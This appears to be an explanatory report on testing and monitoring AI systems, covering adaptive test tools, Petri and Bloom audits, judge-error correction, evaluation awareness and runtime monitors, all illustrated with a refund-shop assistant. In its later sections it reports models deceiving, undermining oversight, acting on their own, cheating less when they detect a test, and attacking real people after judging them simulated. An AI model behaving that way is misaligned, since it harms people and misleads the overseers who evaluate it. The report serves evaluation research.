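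For a tool that already supplies the tests, a factor of two is therefore a better estimate of what adaptation adds than a factor of five or ten. This estimate comes from images and may differ for text.

*Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) extended AdaTest so that users could type requests such as "Write sentences about friendship", as well as steering by the examples they kept. Six practitioners each spent half an hour testing either a sentiment classifier or a chatbot based on GPT-3. They found 0.83 failures per minute, compared with 0.6 to 2 in earlier AdaTest studies and 0.2 to 0.5 with CheckList. Participants in the earlier studies had an easier task because they were given a fixed topic and some starting tests, so the rates don't show which version is best. The language model wrote 80% of the failing tests for the classifier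 and 64% of those for the chatbot.

Rastogi and colleagues also added a third verdict, "Not sure", to "Pass" and "Fail". Participants testing the chatbot chose "Not sure" for about six questions each, often because nobody had specified what a good answer would be. At the refund shop, an employee could choose it for the question about a gift without a receipt on day 31. Whoever owns the policy would then have to decide the right answer before the question could become a test.

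### Repairs that cause new failures

Repairing a model's failures can cause new ones. Ribeiro and Lundberg fine-tuned two models on AdaTest's results and checked them with existing CheckList suites. In the vast majority of cases, the repairs pushed no other topic above a failure rate of 20%. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned an image classifier on 600 pictures from AdaVision, which raised its accuracy on new pictures of the same topics from 72.6% to 91.2%. Its accuracy stayed at 88.4% on a standard benchmark and did not drop for 19 topics that they had chosen because the repairs seemed likely to reduce accuracy there.

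In *Collaborative Development of NLP models*, Khani and Ribeiro (2023) re-examined the AdaTest repairs. They started with the data from six topics that Ribeiro and Lundberg had tested until new failures became hard to find. Their own tool, CoDev, quickly revealed about five more kinds of failure in each topic.

CoDev trains a small "local" model on one topic and generates questions that the local and main models answer differently. At least one of them must be wrong, so every answer from the user corrects at least one model. The shop could train a local model on labelled questions about gifts and send an employee only the questions that it and the assistant answer differently. When someone later fixes the main model on another topic, CoDev compares it with all the local models again, much like a regression suite.

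To measure the side effects of repairs, Khani and Ribeiro fine-tuned one model on a single topic and another model on that topic and a second topic. They then labelled 50 questions about the first topic that the two models answered differently.

| Topics | Data used for the repair | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to conflict | AdaTest | 24 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
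| Likely to conflict | CoDev | 7 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Similar | AdaTest | 18 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| Similar | CoDev | 9 of 50 | 20 of 50 |

The sample contained only questions on which the models disagreed, and such questions may be rare, so these numbers don't mean that the second repair ruined half of all answers on the first topic. Some of CoDev's advantage may also come from having more examples, since it started with AdaTest's data and added to it. But the experiment explains how both papers can be right. A test suite that flags a topic only when its failure rate passes 20% will miss smaller damage, while comparing the model's answers before and after a repair shows which ones changed.

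In a pilot study with four users, CoDev's questions gradually became harder until the users could no longer say what the right answer was. Khani and Ribeiro take this as a sign that the model had learned the clear cases.

### Petri: agents that test on their own

AdaTest, AdaVision and CoDev all need a person to review each round. In October 2025, the AI company Anthropic released Petri, a tool that lets language models hold and score entire test conversations. Its main users are researchers looking for dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving users or resisting shutdown, but the method would also work for testing how a model handles refund requests.

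A Petri test starts with a seed instruction, a short description in plain language of what to try. The shop's seed could be "Play a customer who received a sale item as a gift and disputes the first refusal." A language model called the auditor makes a plan, writes the instructions for the tested model, and plays the customer. It also simulates the tools, so if the assistant looks up the order, the auditor makes up the order details, such as a coat bought 12 days ago at half price. If the assistant correctly refuses the refund, the auditor can roll the conversation back to an earlier point and continue differently. At the end, a judge model scores the transcript on several scales, and people read the transcripts with the worst scores.

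Petri therefore adapts within a conversation, but it runs all the seeds in parallel, and a failure on one doesn't change the others. To follow up on a failure, the researcher has to write new seeds.

In Petri's first large run, Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 seeds. *Petri* reports cases of deception, attempts to undermine oversight, and cooperation with harmful requests. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, and so best, overall score for misaligned behaviour, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic calls the evaluation "very provisional", because 111 scenarios can't cover many unusual situations and the auditors have weaknesses.

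The individual transcripts may be more informative than the ranking. Some models, acting as agents in a fictional company, tried to report the company for wrongdoing without being asked. Anthropic then changed one part of the scenario at a time. The models reported less often if their instructions gave them less freedom to act, if the company's leaders weren't involved, or if the wrongdoing was less serious. But some still tried to report plainly harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. A fixed questionnaire could have measured this behaviour only if its author had expected it.

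Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds, for a total of 181. It also reduced the dependence on any single auditor or judge by having two auditor models run every seed and three judge models score each transcript, which gave 362 transcripts and 1,086 scores per tested model. The third version of Petri lets users change the auditor and the tested system separately. An add-on described in Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* runs audits inside real coding agents, partly to make the audits harder to recognise as tests.

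Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models tend to sabotage AI research. Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, which matters because a company that ranks its own models against those of competitors has a conflict of interest.

Petri's auditor improvises, which helps it explore but makes its tests hard to repeat. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out that the auditor invents new files, users and tool results in each run. If the assistant refuses a refund in one run and promises one in the next, the cause may be a new prompt, chance, or a more persistent simulated customer.

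### Bloom: measuring one behaviour

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, built a companion tool for researchers who already know which behaviour they want to measure. To use it, the shop would describe the behaviour, such as "promises refunds that the policy excludes when a customer is upset", and could add example conversations. Bloom then goes through four stages:

1. Understanding: a language model works out what the behaviour is and how it might show itself.
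2. Ideation: it writes many scenarios that could bring the behaviour out, each with a situation, a simulated user and instructions for the tested model.
3. Rollout: an agent plays out the scenarios, simulating the user and any tools.
4. Judgment: a judge model scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears, and a second one summarises the whole set.

The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7.

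To check that Bloom measures what it should, Gupta and colleagues gave Claude models secret instructions to behave oddly, for example to flatter users or to become more cheerful as a conversation goes on. They ran 50 conversations with each altered model and 50 with the same model without the instructions. Bloom clearly distinguished the two for nine of ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, but the transcripts showed that the unaltered model already promoted itself about as often as the altered one, so that result seems to have been accurate too. The test was fairly easy, though, because Gupta and colleagues used the same description to instruct the altered model and to define what Bloom should look for, and a real fault rarely matches the tester's description so well.

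They also scored 40 transcripts by hand to compare judge models with people. The best of 11 judge models, Claude Opus 4.1, reached a rank correlation of 0.86 with their scores, where 1 would mean that both put the transcripts in the same order. With only 40 transcripts, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.75 to 0.92. Gupta and colleagues had also improved the judge's instructions by studying the mistakes of Claude models, which may have favoured this judge. A judge can also rank transcripts well but score them all two points too high, which would inflate the share above 7. In this sample, the judge and the researchers agreed best on very high and very low scores.

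The result also depends on which model conducts the conversations. For the model that became more cheerful over time, the altered and unaltered versions differed by only about one point when GPT-5 conducted the conversations, but by about six when other models did. A tester who used only GPT-5 could have concluded that the behaviour barely existed.

Gupta and colleagues recommend using Petri to discover behaviours and then Bloom to measure them, because one tool can't easily do both jobs. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of conversations on some subject. If three of Petri's seeds touch on that subject and each runs once, the chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. With 100 Bloom conversations on the subject, the chance is over 99%, but somebody has to think of the subject first. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* now combines the two tools. Bloom writes the seeds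 and the scoring guide, and Petri's auditor and judge run and score the conversations.

Gupta and colleagues consider Bloom less suited to checking objective correctness, such as whether code works, because the judge may not be able to tell whether an answer is correct. The refund shop would need to give its judge at least the policy and the details of the simulated order.

### Adversarial testing and its failure rates

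In adversarial testing, also called red teaming, the tester tries to make the system fail. Automated versions use the usual adaptive loop, with one language model writing the attempts and another scoring the results.

Deliberately searching for failures finds ones that ordinary sampling would almost never reach. If a customer service assistant grants an absurd refund in one of a million ordinary conversations, testers would need about three million random conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it. A tester who suspects what might cause it could find it in an afternoon. Some customers also have a financial reason to look for it. Once one of them shares a wording that works, others may use it hundreds of times a week, so the failure's past frequency is a poor guide to the risk.

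For the same reason, the share of adversarial tests that fail doesn't tell the shop how often the assistant fails in use. The failure rate in use, Σ P(x) · q(x), weights each input's chance of failure by its share of real conversations. A test generator instead measures

Σ G(x) · q(x),

where G(x) is the share of x among the generated tests. The system is the same, but the weights are different, and an adaptive generator shifts them toward inputs with a high q(x) on purpose. Suppose 50 of the shop's 100,000 weekly conversations concern gifts bought in a sale, and the assistant gets 80% of them wrong. A test session that ends up on this topic will report a failure rate near 80%. In real use, the topic produces 40 failures a week, or 0.04% of conversations.

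In the AdaVision study, Gao and colleagues took topics on which an image classifier had done poorly and collected new pictures for each. The classifier failed on 28% of these pictures, compared with 1.3% of ordinary photos of the same six kinds of object. Neither figure is the failure rate for any particular user. Anthropic similarly warns that Petri's scores depend on how many of the seeds could provoke a behaviour, a number it calls "largely arbitrary".

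Even comparisons between two systems or two methods can mislead. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that attack success rates, the shares of adversarial attempts that succeed, are comparable only if they estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare and measure those quantities accurately. Researchers often break the first condition by counting success differently. If an attempt works one time in 100, a tester who tries each question once will report a rate of about 1%, while a tester who tries each question 100 times and counts it as a success if any attempt worked will report about 63%.

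Choosing tests because an earlier system failed them can also make a new system look better than it is. Suppose two refund assistants each fail in 200 conversations a week, but in different ones. The second will look nearly perfect on a test set made from the first assistant's failures, although customers would notice no improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports results on a benchmark built around conversations that earlier models had not handled well. OpenAI states that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic", and the card has a separate section for representative prompts.

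## When is a failure found by a generated test a real failure?

Suppose a night of automated testing leaves the refund shop with 100 reported failures. Before anyone changes the assistant, an employee has to find out how many of them are real. A reported failure can be false in three ways:

- The input doesn't belong to the task. The generator has written "I bought this coat last week and sent it back 40 days ago. Where's my money?" No employee could decide if this customer is owed a refund, so neither a yes nor a no from the assistant counts as a mistake.
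- The expected answer is wrong. The generator started from "I bought these shoes 25 days ago", for which a refund is right, and reworded it as "I bought these shoes about five weeks ago" without changing the expected answer. The assistant correctly refuses, and the test reports a failure.
- The judge model misreads the output. The assistant writes "I can't refund the coat because it was on sale, but if it turns out to be faulty, we'll give you your money back." The policy does cover faulty goods, but the judge picks up the last few words and reports a false promise.

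False failures can do harm as well as waste time. If the shop fine-tunes the assistant to pay the customer with the five-week-old shoes, the change introduces a new fault.

Ordinary programs reject some unsuitable inputs. For example, a square root function can raise an error when it receives a negative number. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, point out that a classifier of animal pictures has no such check and names an animal even when given a picture of a car. They call an input valid if a person who knows the task can confidently give it one of the task's labels. A valid input need not be realistic, since a heavily edited photo of a dog may look fake and still obviously show a dog.

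### How often generators lose the right answer

Riccio and Tonella measured how many of the failures reported by five test generators, including DeepXplore and their own DeepJanus, were real. The three tasks were recognising handwritten digits, house numbers in street photos, and objects in ordinary photos. Every test started from an image that the classifier labelled correctly, always a 5 in the digit tasks and a pizza in the photo task. Each generator then altered images until it had 100 misclassified images for each digit task and 20 for the photo task. DeepJanus was not used in the photo task because it needs a simple geometric description of the image, which isn't available for a pizza.

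Riccio and Tonella recruited 220 people online to say what the altered images showed, or that they showed nothing suitable. Two people looked at each image, and the researchers discarded it if the two disagreed about whether it was valid. In each cell below, the first number is the share of images that people considered valid, and the second is the share of those that still showed a 5 or a pizza.

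| Generator | What it changes | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Brightness and patches of pixels | 81%, 92% | 77%, 79% | 90%, 94% |
| DLFuzz | Pixels, by adding faint noise | 100%, 99% | 96%, 50% | 100%, 95% |
| Sinvad | The code from which a generative model draws the image | 100%, 58% | 90%, 9% | 60%, 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | Features inside a generative model | 99%, 54% | 81%, 46% | 100%, 100% |
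| DeepJanus | The curve that describes the digit | 100%, 93% | 61%, 9% | – |

A reported failure is real only if the image is valid and has kept its label, so the share of real failures is the share of valid images multiplied by the share of those that kept their label. For DLFuzz on handwritten digits this gives 99%, compared with only about 8% for Sinvad on house numbers. Sinvad's images looked like valid house numbers, but most no longer showed a 5, so the classifier may well have classified them correctly.

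The generators that change an image least tend to keep its label, but their images stay close to those the tester already had. Generative models produce new images but more easily turn one digit into another. The low figures for house numbers are probably due in part to photos that were already hard to read. DLFuzz kept the label in only half of its valid house-number images, even though the faint noise it adds can hardly turn a 5 into a different digit.

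Text generators face the same trade-off, as the false alarms from rewording in Cho and colleagues' metamorphic tests showed.

### Can software filter out the invalid tests?

Checking every test by hand is slow, so Riccio and Tonella also tried two automated validators, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both use a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild the images in the training data. If the network rebuilds a new image badly, the image is probably unlike the training data, and the validator rejects it. The validators classified 84% of the generated images as valid. Their verdicts matched human judgments on 78% of images, which Riccio and Tonella describe as a good match.

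The published counts support a less favourable reading. People considered about 88% of the images valid (averaged over the tasks, as the 78% is), so a rule that accepted every image would have agreed with them more often than the validators did. Validators are meant to catch invalid images. People identified 95 of these, of which SelfOracle rejected 29 and DAIV 40. But most of these rejections came from DeepJanus's house numbers, where both validators rejected almost every image, including 46 that people could read. Of the other 65 invalid images, DAIV rejected 10 and SelfOracle none.

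The validators did poorly because they measure how closely an image resembles the training data, whereas people judge what it shows. DAIV rejected 59 readable digits from DLFuzz, whose noise had left specks on the normally black background. In the photo task, both validators accepted meaningless patchworks of realistic textures. Neither validator checks whether the label is still right, and wrong labels were the more common problem in this study.

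A language model can filter the shop's tests by meaning, which these validators couldn't do. But if the shop only asks it "Could a customer have written this?", it will accept the message about the five-week-old shoes, and the wrong expected answer will stay in the suite. A better check uses people, as the study did. Two employees read the message and the policy, then each decide on the refund without seeing the expected answer. The shop keeps the test only if both decisions match that answer.

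### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Even when every test is valid, a judge that is usually right can give a badly wrong failure rate. Suppose the shop's judge model catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good conversations. In a week with 100,000 conversations and 200 failures, it flags 180 of the failures and 998 of the 99,800 good conversations. The measured failure rate is 1.18%, almost six times the true rate of 0.2%, and only 15% of the flagged conversations contain a real failure.

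If p is the true failure rate, d the judge's detection rate and f its false-alarm rate, the judge reports

r = d · p + f · (1 − p).

Solving for p gives the correction

p = (r − f) / (d − f).

For the shop, this gives (1.178% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.2%, which is the true rate. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect medical test.

The correction works this well only because the example assumes that the shop knows f exactly. When failures are rare, nearly all of r consists of false alarms, and the formula subtracts two almost equal numbers. A small error in f then has a large effect on the result:

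| False-alarm rate the shop assumes | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.42% |
| 0.9% | 0.31% |
| 1.0% (the true value) | 0.20% |
| 1.1% | 0.09% |
| 1.2% | −0.02% |

To measure f, the shop could have employees check 1,000 good conversations and count how many the judge flags. If it flags 10, the 95% confidence interval for f runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, so there could be anywhere from no failures to about 760 a week. To know f to within 0.1 percentage points, employees would have to check about 38,000 good conversations, which would take 1,900 hours at three minutes each. This uncertainty matters little when failures are common. If the assistant failed in 20% of conversations, assuming f is 1.2% instead of 1% would change the corrected rate only from 20% to 19.8%.

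Errors in the detection rate matter much less. If the shop believes the judge catches 80% of failures instead of 90%, the corrected rate rises only from 0.2% to 0.23%.

For rare failures, the shop would do better to have employees read the 1,178 flagged conversations, which takes about 59 hours. They would confirm 180 failures, and dividing by the detection rate of 90% gives the true number, 200. The shop no longer needs the false-alarm rate, and a rough value for the detection rate is enough. If the judge has caught 90 of 100 known failures, the estimate is between about 190 and 220 failures a week.

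Both methods assume that the judge has the same error rates on the generated tests as on the conversations used to check it. Adaptive generators tend to break this assumption because they drift toward outputs that the judge misclassifies. The shop therefore has to measure the judge's error rates again on the generated tests. A correlation with human scores, like the one for Bloom's judge, isn't enough, because it doesn't give the false-alarm rate.

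Judges also seem to make fewer mistakes when they score one property at a time. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, labelled 65 Petri transcripts by hand and compared several judges against those labels. A judge that scored a single property per call matched the labels better than Petri's default judge, which scores all properties together. The shop could likewise ask "Did the assistant promise a refund?" separately from any question about politeness. However, all 65 transcripts had already been flagged for the property in question, so the comparison can't show how many cases the judges miss in unflagged transcripts.

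### Passes that wouldn't hold in use

A test can also produce a false pass when the model recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behaves better than it would with a real customer. The test customers at the refund shop might all write in complete sentences and quote the order number 12345, whereas real ones write "hi coat doesnt fit can i get money back". If the assistant recognised 90% of the tests and made no false promises in those, the measured failure rate for a topic would be 1% when the true rate was 10%. The shop couldn't correct for this as it can for judge error, because it has no labelled examples of conversations in which the assistant recognised a test without saying so.

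Recent models very often raise the possibility that they are being tested. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. This figure appears in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

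A model can consider that it might be in a test without being convinced of it, and without changing what it does. Interpreting the 96% also requires knowing how often the model has the same suspicion in real use. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave two Claude models real messages in which users had asked for something harmful, and the models mentioned a possible test in about 1% of their responses.

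Some evidence suggests that awareness of being tested now affects behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick, "very tentative" experiment that gave Claude models a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. When the prompt included a line saying the task was part of a benchmark, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated in few of the other planted traps, but it did exploit weaknesses in a programming task that nobody had designed as a trap, so a tester who relied on the traps would have overestimated its honesty.

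Anthropic's own tests of Mythos 5.2 are consistent with this. The company looked for signs of test awareness in the model's internal states. In 43% of the transcripts from its automated audits, these signs were connected to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

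A model may also behave worse when it thinks that nothing is real. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated. By the same logic, the shop shouldn't dismiss a false promise just because the assistant noted that the customer looked invented.

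### Making generated tests more realistic

Some signs that give a test away are avoidable, such as an implausible order number or a customer who never makes a typing error, but others are part of the situation being tested. A test of whether the assistant resists a customer who claims to be the shop's owner has to include that claim, even if it looks suspicious. In the second version of Petri, Anthropic tried to remove only the avoidable signs. A separate model checked each of the auditor's messages and sent back any that looked unrealistic to be rewritten. Researchers also rewrote the seed instructions by hand, adding specific names and places and moving the opportunities for misbehaviour to later in the conversation. On Claude models, the two changes together reduced the rate of evaluation awareness by a median of 47%. But some models then took fewer unrequested actions, apparently because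 they had overlooked the better-hidden opportunities, so making a test less obvious can also produce false passes.

These figures include only awareness that a model puts into words. Kissane and colleagues used a measure that doesn't depend on such statements. They showed a judge model one transcript from a test and one from real use and asked it which was the test. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge mistakes the test for the real conversation, so 50% would mean it can't tell them apart. With Petri's usual auditor, which invents everything itself, the rate was 4.6% for a set of programming tasks. When the auditor could draw on a library of real system prompts, tool descriptions and program code, the rate rose to 32.8%.

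The tested model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had to fix a program so that it passed an impossible test, without changing the test. The model cheated about as often in the realistic versions as in the others. This is mildly reassuring for existing tests, but the experiment had only 50 audits per condition, and the judge could still identify the test in two-thirds of the pairs. The researchers suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain whether it is being tested.

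Real materials helped much less when the situation was strange. In a scenario where the model could prevent its own shutdown, the realism win rate stayed near 0% even with real materials. Rewriting the scenario raised the rate to 15%, and adding the materials to the rewritten scenario raised it to 19%. Real conversations about harmful subjects also looked more like tests to the judge than ordinary real conversations did, so 50% may be the wrong target for such scenarios.

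Ahlqvist and colleagues improved realism by spending more computation on each message. Before the auditor sends anything, it writes four candidate messages. A second copy of the tested model criticises each candidate and the auditor revises it, twice over. The copy compares the versions in pairs and picks the one that looks most like real use. Across 149 scenarios, this raised the realism win rate for all four tested models:

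| Tested model | Ordinary Petri | With criticism and revision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

For programming tasks, Ahlqvist and colleagues also ran the tested model inside a real coding agent, such as Claude Code, to give it genuine instructions and tools. This raised the rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, but the rate stayed at 3% or less for the other four models. Combining the two methods worked better than either alone for every model.

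A more realistic test may no longer test what it was meant to. The revised conversations followed their original instructions less closely, especially when GPT-5.5 provided the criticism. It considered the test's purpose only 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. Altered house numbers have a similar problem, since a convincing picture may no longer show a 5. But scenarios that stayed on topic also became more realistic, so drifting from the instructions doesn't explain all of the gain.

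The revised conversations also revealed different failures. These conversations were longer and less blunt, and introduced harmful requests gradually as part of routine work. Sonnet 4.6 complied with some requests in this form that it had refused when the ordinary auditor stated the harm openly. GPT-5.5 showed less worrying behaviour than before, partly because the revised scenarios left out the dramatic situations in which it had taken drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator.

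Revising conversations this way costs far more than an ordinary audit. For about the same money, the auditor could have 235 turns per scenario instead of 30 and try several approaches. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that the worst conversation from a longer audit contained more worrying behaviour than the revised conversations did, but was much less realistic. Even the most realistic conversations from the longer audits had a realism win rate of only 18% for Sonnet 4.6, compared with 28% for the revised ones on the same scenarios. More turns are therefore better for a tester who wants to find as many failures as possible, while more revision is better for one who needs to trust that a model which passes would also behave well in real use.

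The refund shop can make its tests more realistic with little effort, since it already has the assistant's real prompt, its real order system and thousands of real customer messages to imitate. But it shouldn't expect gains as large as those in programming, because Kissane and colleagues tried to make ordinary chat audits more realistic and failed.

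## What can monitoring a deployed system detect, and what does it miss?

A runtime monitor examines a system's inputs, outputs or internal signals during use and raises alarms. It works on messages from real customers, so nobody has to guess the operational profile or worry about whether the messages are realistic. But real messages arrive without expected answers, so monitors use other signals that are easier to obtain. Some of these are only loosely related to the failures that the owners care about.

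### Service health and input drift

The oldest signals are operational measures such as response times, crashes, error rates and costs. They can reveal some wrong answers indirectly. If the shop's order database stops responding and the assistant starts guessing purchase dates, failed lookups will rise sharply within minutes. But all these measures will look normal if the assistant makes a false promise while its data is available.

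Drift monitors compare recent inputs with those of a reference period. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish data drift, a change in the distribution of inputs, from concept drift, a change in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. Engineers often use data drift as a stand-in for accuracy because they rarely have the correct answers while a system is running. One common measure is the population stability index,

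PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) · ln(aᵢ / eᵢ),

where eᵢ is the share of inputs in category i during the reference period and aᵢ is the share now. A category adds nothing if its share has stayed the same, and a positive amount if its share has risen or fallen. Here the shop compares the first week of January with an ordinary week in autumn:

| Topic | Autumn | January | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late returns | 40% | 30% | 0.03 |
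| Sale items | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Gifts | 10% | 30% | 0.22 |
| Faulty goods | 30% | 20% | 0.04 |

The total is 0.29, mostly because of gifts. By a common rule of thumb, a value above 0.25 means a large shift and a value below 0.1 a negligible one. A significance test could serve the shop worse than these conventional limits, because with 100,000 conversations in each week it would raise alarms over trivial changes. For example, a rise in gift questions from 10% to 10.4% is about three standard errors. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 academic and industry sources and lists this oversensitivity as an open problem, along with the difficulty of telling real drift from seasonal variation.

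### Drift without failure, and failure without drift

The January customers were returning Christmas presents. If the assistant handles ordinary gifts as well as everything else, the failure rate stays at 0.2% and the drift alarm does not uncover a problem.

In March, the shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14, and nobody updates the assistant's prompt. Customers keep asking the same questions, so the PSI stays near zero. But if 3% of conversations concern purchases made 15 to 30 days ago, the assistant now gives about 3,000 customers a week an answer that was right in February but is now wrong. The PSI misses this change, called concept drift, because it tracks only P(x), the mix of inputs in the formula for the failure rate, and the policy change affected q(x), the chance of a wrong answer.

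Failures can also occur without drift. If, ever since its launch, the assistant has mishandled gifts bought in a sale, the reference period includes those conversations, so every later week looks normal by comparison. Many of the shop's 200 weekly failures may be of this kind.

The shop needs correct answers for at least a sample of conversations to detect concept drift directly. This is probably why so few teams monitor it. In the 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues, only two of the 94 sources include monitoring for concept drift.

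### Unfamiliar inputs

The PSI describes a whole week of conversations. Other monitors examine inputs one at a time and raise an alarm when an input looks unlike the training data. SelfOracle, which did poorly as a filter for generated images, was originally a monitor of this kind. Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe how it warns a self-driving car of trouble ahead. Engineers set it up in four steps:

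1. They record camera images during normal driving and train SelfOracle's network to compress each image x and rebuild it as x′.
2. For each image, they compute the reconstruction error e, which is the average of (x − x′)² over all pixels and colour channels.
3. They fit a gamma distribution, a skewed curve that covers only positive values, to these errors.
4. They choose an acceptable false-alarm rate ε and set the threshold at θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε), where F is the cumulative form of the fitted distribution. In normal driving, a share ε of the errors should exceed θ.

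On the road, SelfOracle raises an alarm when the average error over several recent images exceeds θ. Averaging keeps one odd frame from triggering the alarm. In one of Stocco and Calzana's examples, the fitted curve had a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, giving an average error of 0.038. The threshold θ is then about 0.056 for a false-alarm rate of 5% and 0.065 for 1%.

SelfOracle was tested in a simulator with three driving networks on three tracks, with added darkness, rain, snow and fog that were absent from the networks' training data. With the target false-alarm rate, ε, set to 5%, the most sensitive version predicted 77% of the crashes and departures from the road at least four seconds ahead. Its false-alarm rate was 4.6% under normal conditions but 11.9% under the changed conditions, where only 28% of the alarms came before a crash or departure. Lowering ε to 1% reduced the share of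 crashes and departures predicted to 56% and raised the share of correct alarms only to 32%.

Choosing ε therefore controls the false-alarm rate only while inputs resemble the reference data, which is when the monitor is least needed. It also doesn't determine what share of alarms are correct, because that depends on how common failures are. In the simulator, about one three-second stretch in 17 led to a misbehaviour. If only one in 10,000 did, and a monitor caught 77% of those stretches with a 4.6% false-alarm rate, about one in 600 of its alarms would be correct.

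The shop could build a similar monitor for text. It would turn each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and measure the distance to the nearest message from last month. A threshold that 1% of ordinary messages exceed would produce about 1,000 alarms a week. Some would be useful, such as those triggered by the first questions about a new kind of gift card. But the monitor would miss a question about a present bought in the sale, which the assistant gets wrong, because similar questions were asked last month.

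### Uncertainty, later outcomes and judge models

A model's uncertainty is another possible stand-in for correctness. Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, in *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, propose monitors built on such signals because they don't need labelled data. For the assistant, a simple version would ask the model each customer's question four more times and raise an alarm if the decisions differ. This takes five times as many model calls, and it is least likely to catch the mistakes the assistant makes most consistently. If the assistant gives a wrong answer 80% of the time on gifts from a sale, all four repeats will agree with a wrong first answer in 41% of cases (0.8⁴), and if it gives the wrong answer every time, the monitor will never raise an alarm.

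The shop may learn of some failures only after a delay. Its accounts department may discover a false promise when the coat reaches the warehouse two weeks later, by which time the assistant will have made about 400 more. Many failures never appear in the returns data, because a customer whom the assistant wrongly refuses may keep the shoes. Blocking a suspicious refund can also remove the evidence, because the shop may never learn whether the refund was justified.

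A judge model that reads sampled conversations comes closest to checking the answer itself, because it can compare the answer with the policy. But the sample has to be large. A random sample of 1,000 conversations a week contains two failures on average, and none in about one week out of seven. If the shop raises an alarm at six or more failures, it will get a false alarm in about one week out of 60. If the failure rate doubles, the alarm will go off in only 21% of weeks, so even with a perfect judge the shop would take nearly five weeks on average to notice. With a sample of 10,000 and an alarm at 31 failures, it would notice in the first week more than nine times out of ten. Employees would need 500 hours to read that many conversations, so a judge model has to do most of the reading.

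Some monitors also read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. AISI reported in 2026 that recent models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so these monitors are becoming less dependable.

### Why most alarms are false

Now let the shop run a monitor on all 100,000 weekly conversations. Like the judge model in the earlier example, it catches 90% of the 200 failures, but it wrongly flags 2% of the good conversations instead of 1%. The false alarms double to 1,996, so only 180 of 2,176 alarms (8%) are right, compared with 15% before. With failure rate p, detection rate d and false-alarm rate f, this share is

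d · p / (d · p + f · (1 − p)).

At three minutes per alarm, the review takes 109 hours a week, or about three full-time employees. This is still a better use of their time than reading at random, which would find about four failures in the same number of hours. But reviewers who dismiss eleven alarms for every one they confirm may start dismissing them too quickly. Fifteen of the sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed report problems with poor alerts and badly set thresholds, and warn that such alerts desensitise engineers.

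Raising the detection rate would hardly help. Even if the monitor caught every failure, only 9% of its alarms would be correct. For half of them to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to 0.18%.

Most monitors produce a score, so the shop can choose where to set the threshold. The options might look like this:

| Threshold | Failures caught | False-alarm rate | Alarms per week | Alarms that are right | Review time |
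|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 120 | 0.2% | 320 | 38% | 16 hours |
| Medium | 180 | 2% | 2,176 | 8% | 109 hours |
| Loose | 196 | 10% | 10,176 | 2% | 509 hours |

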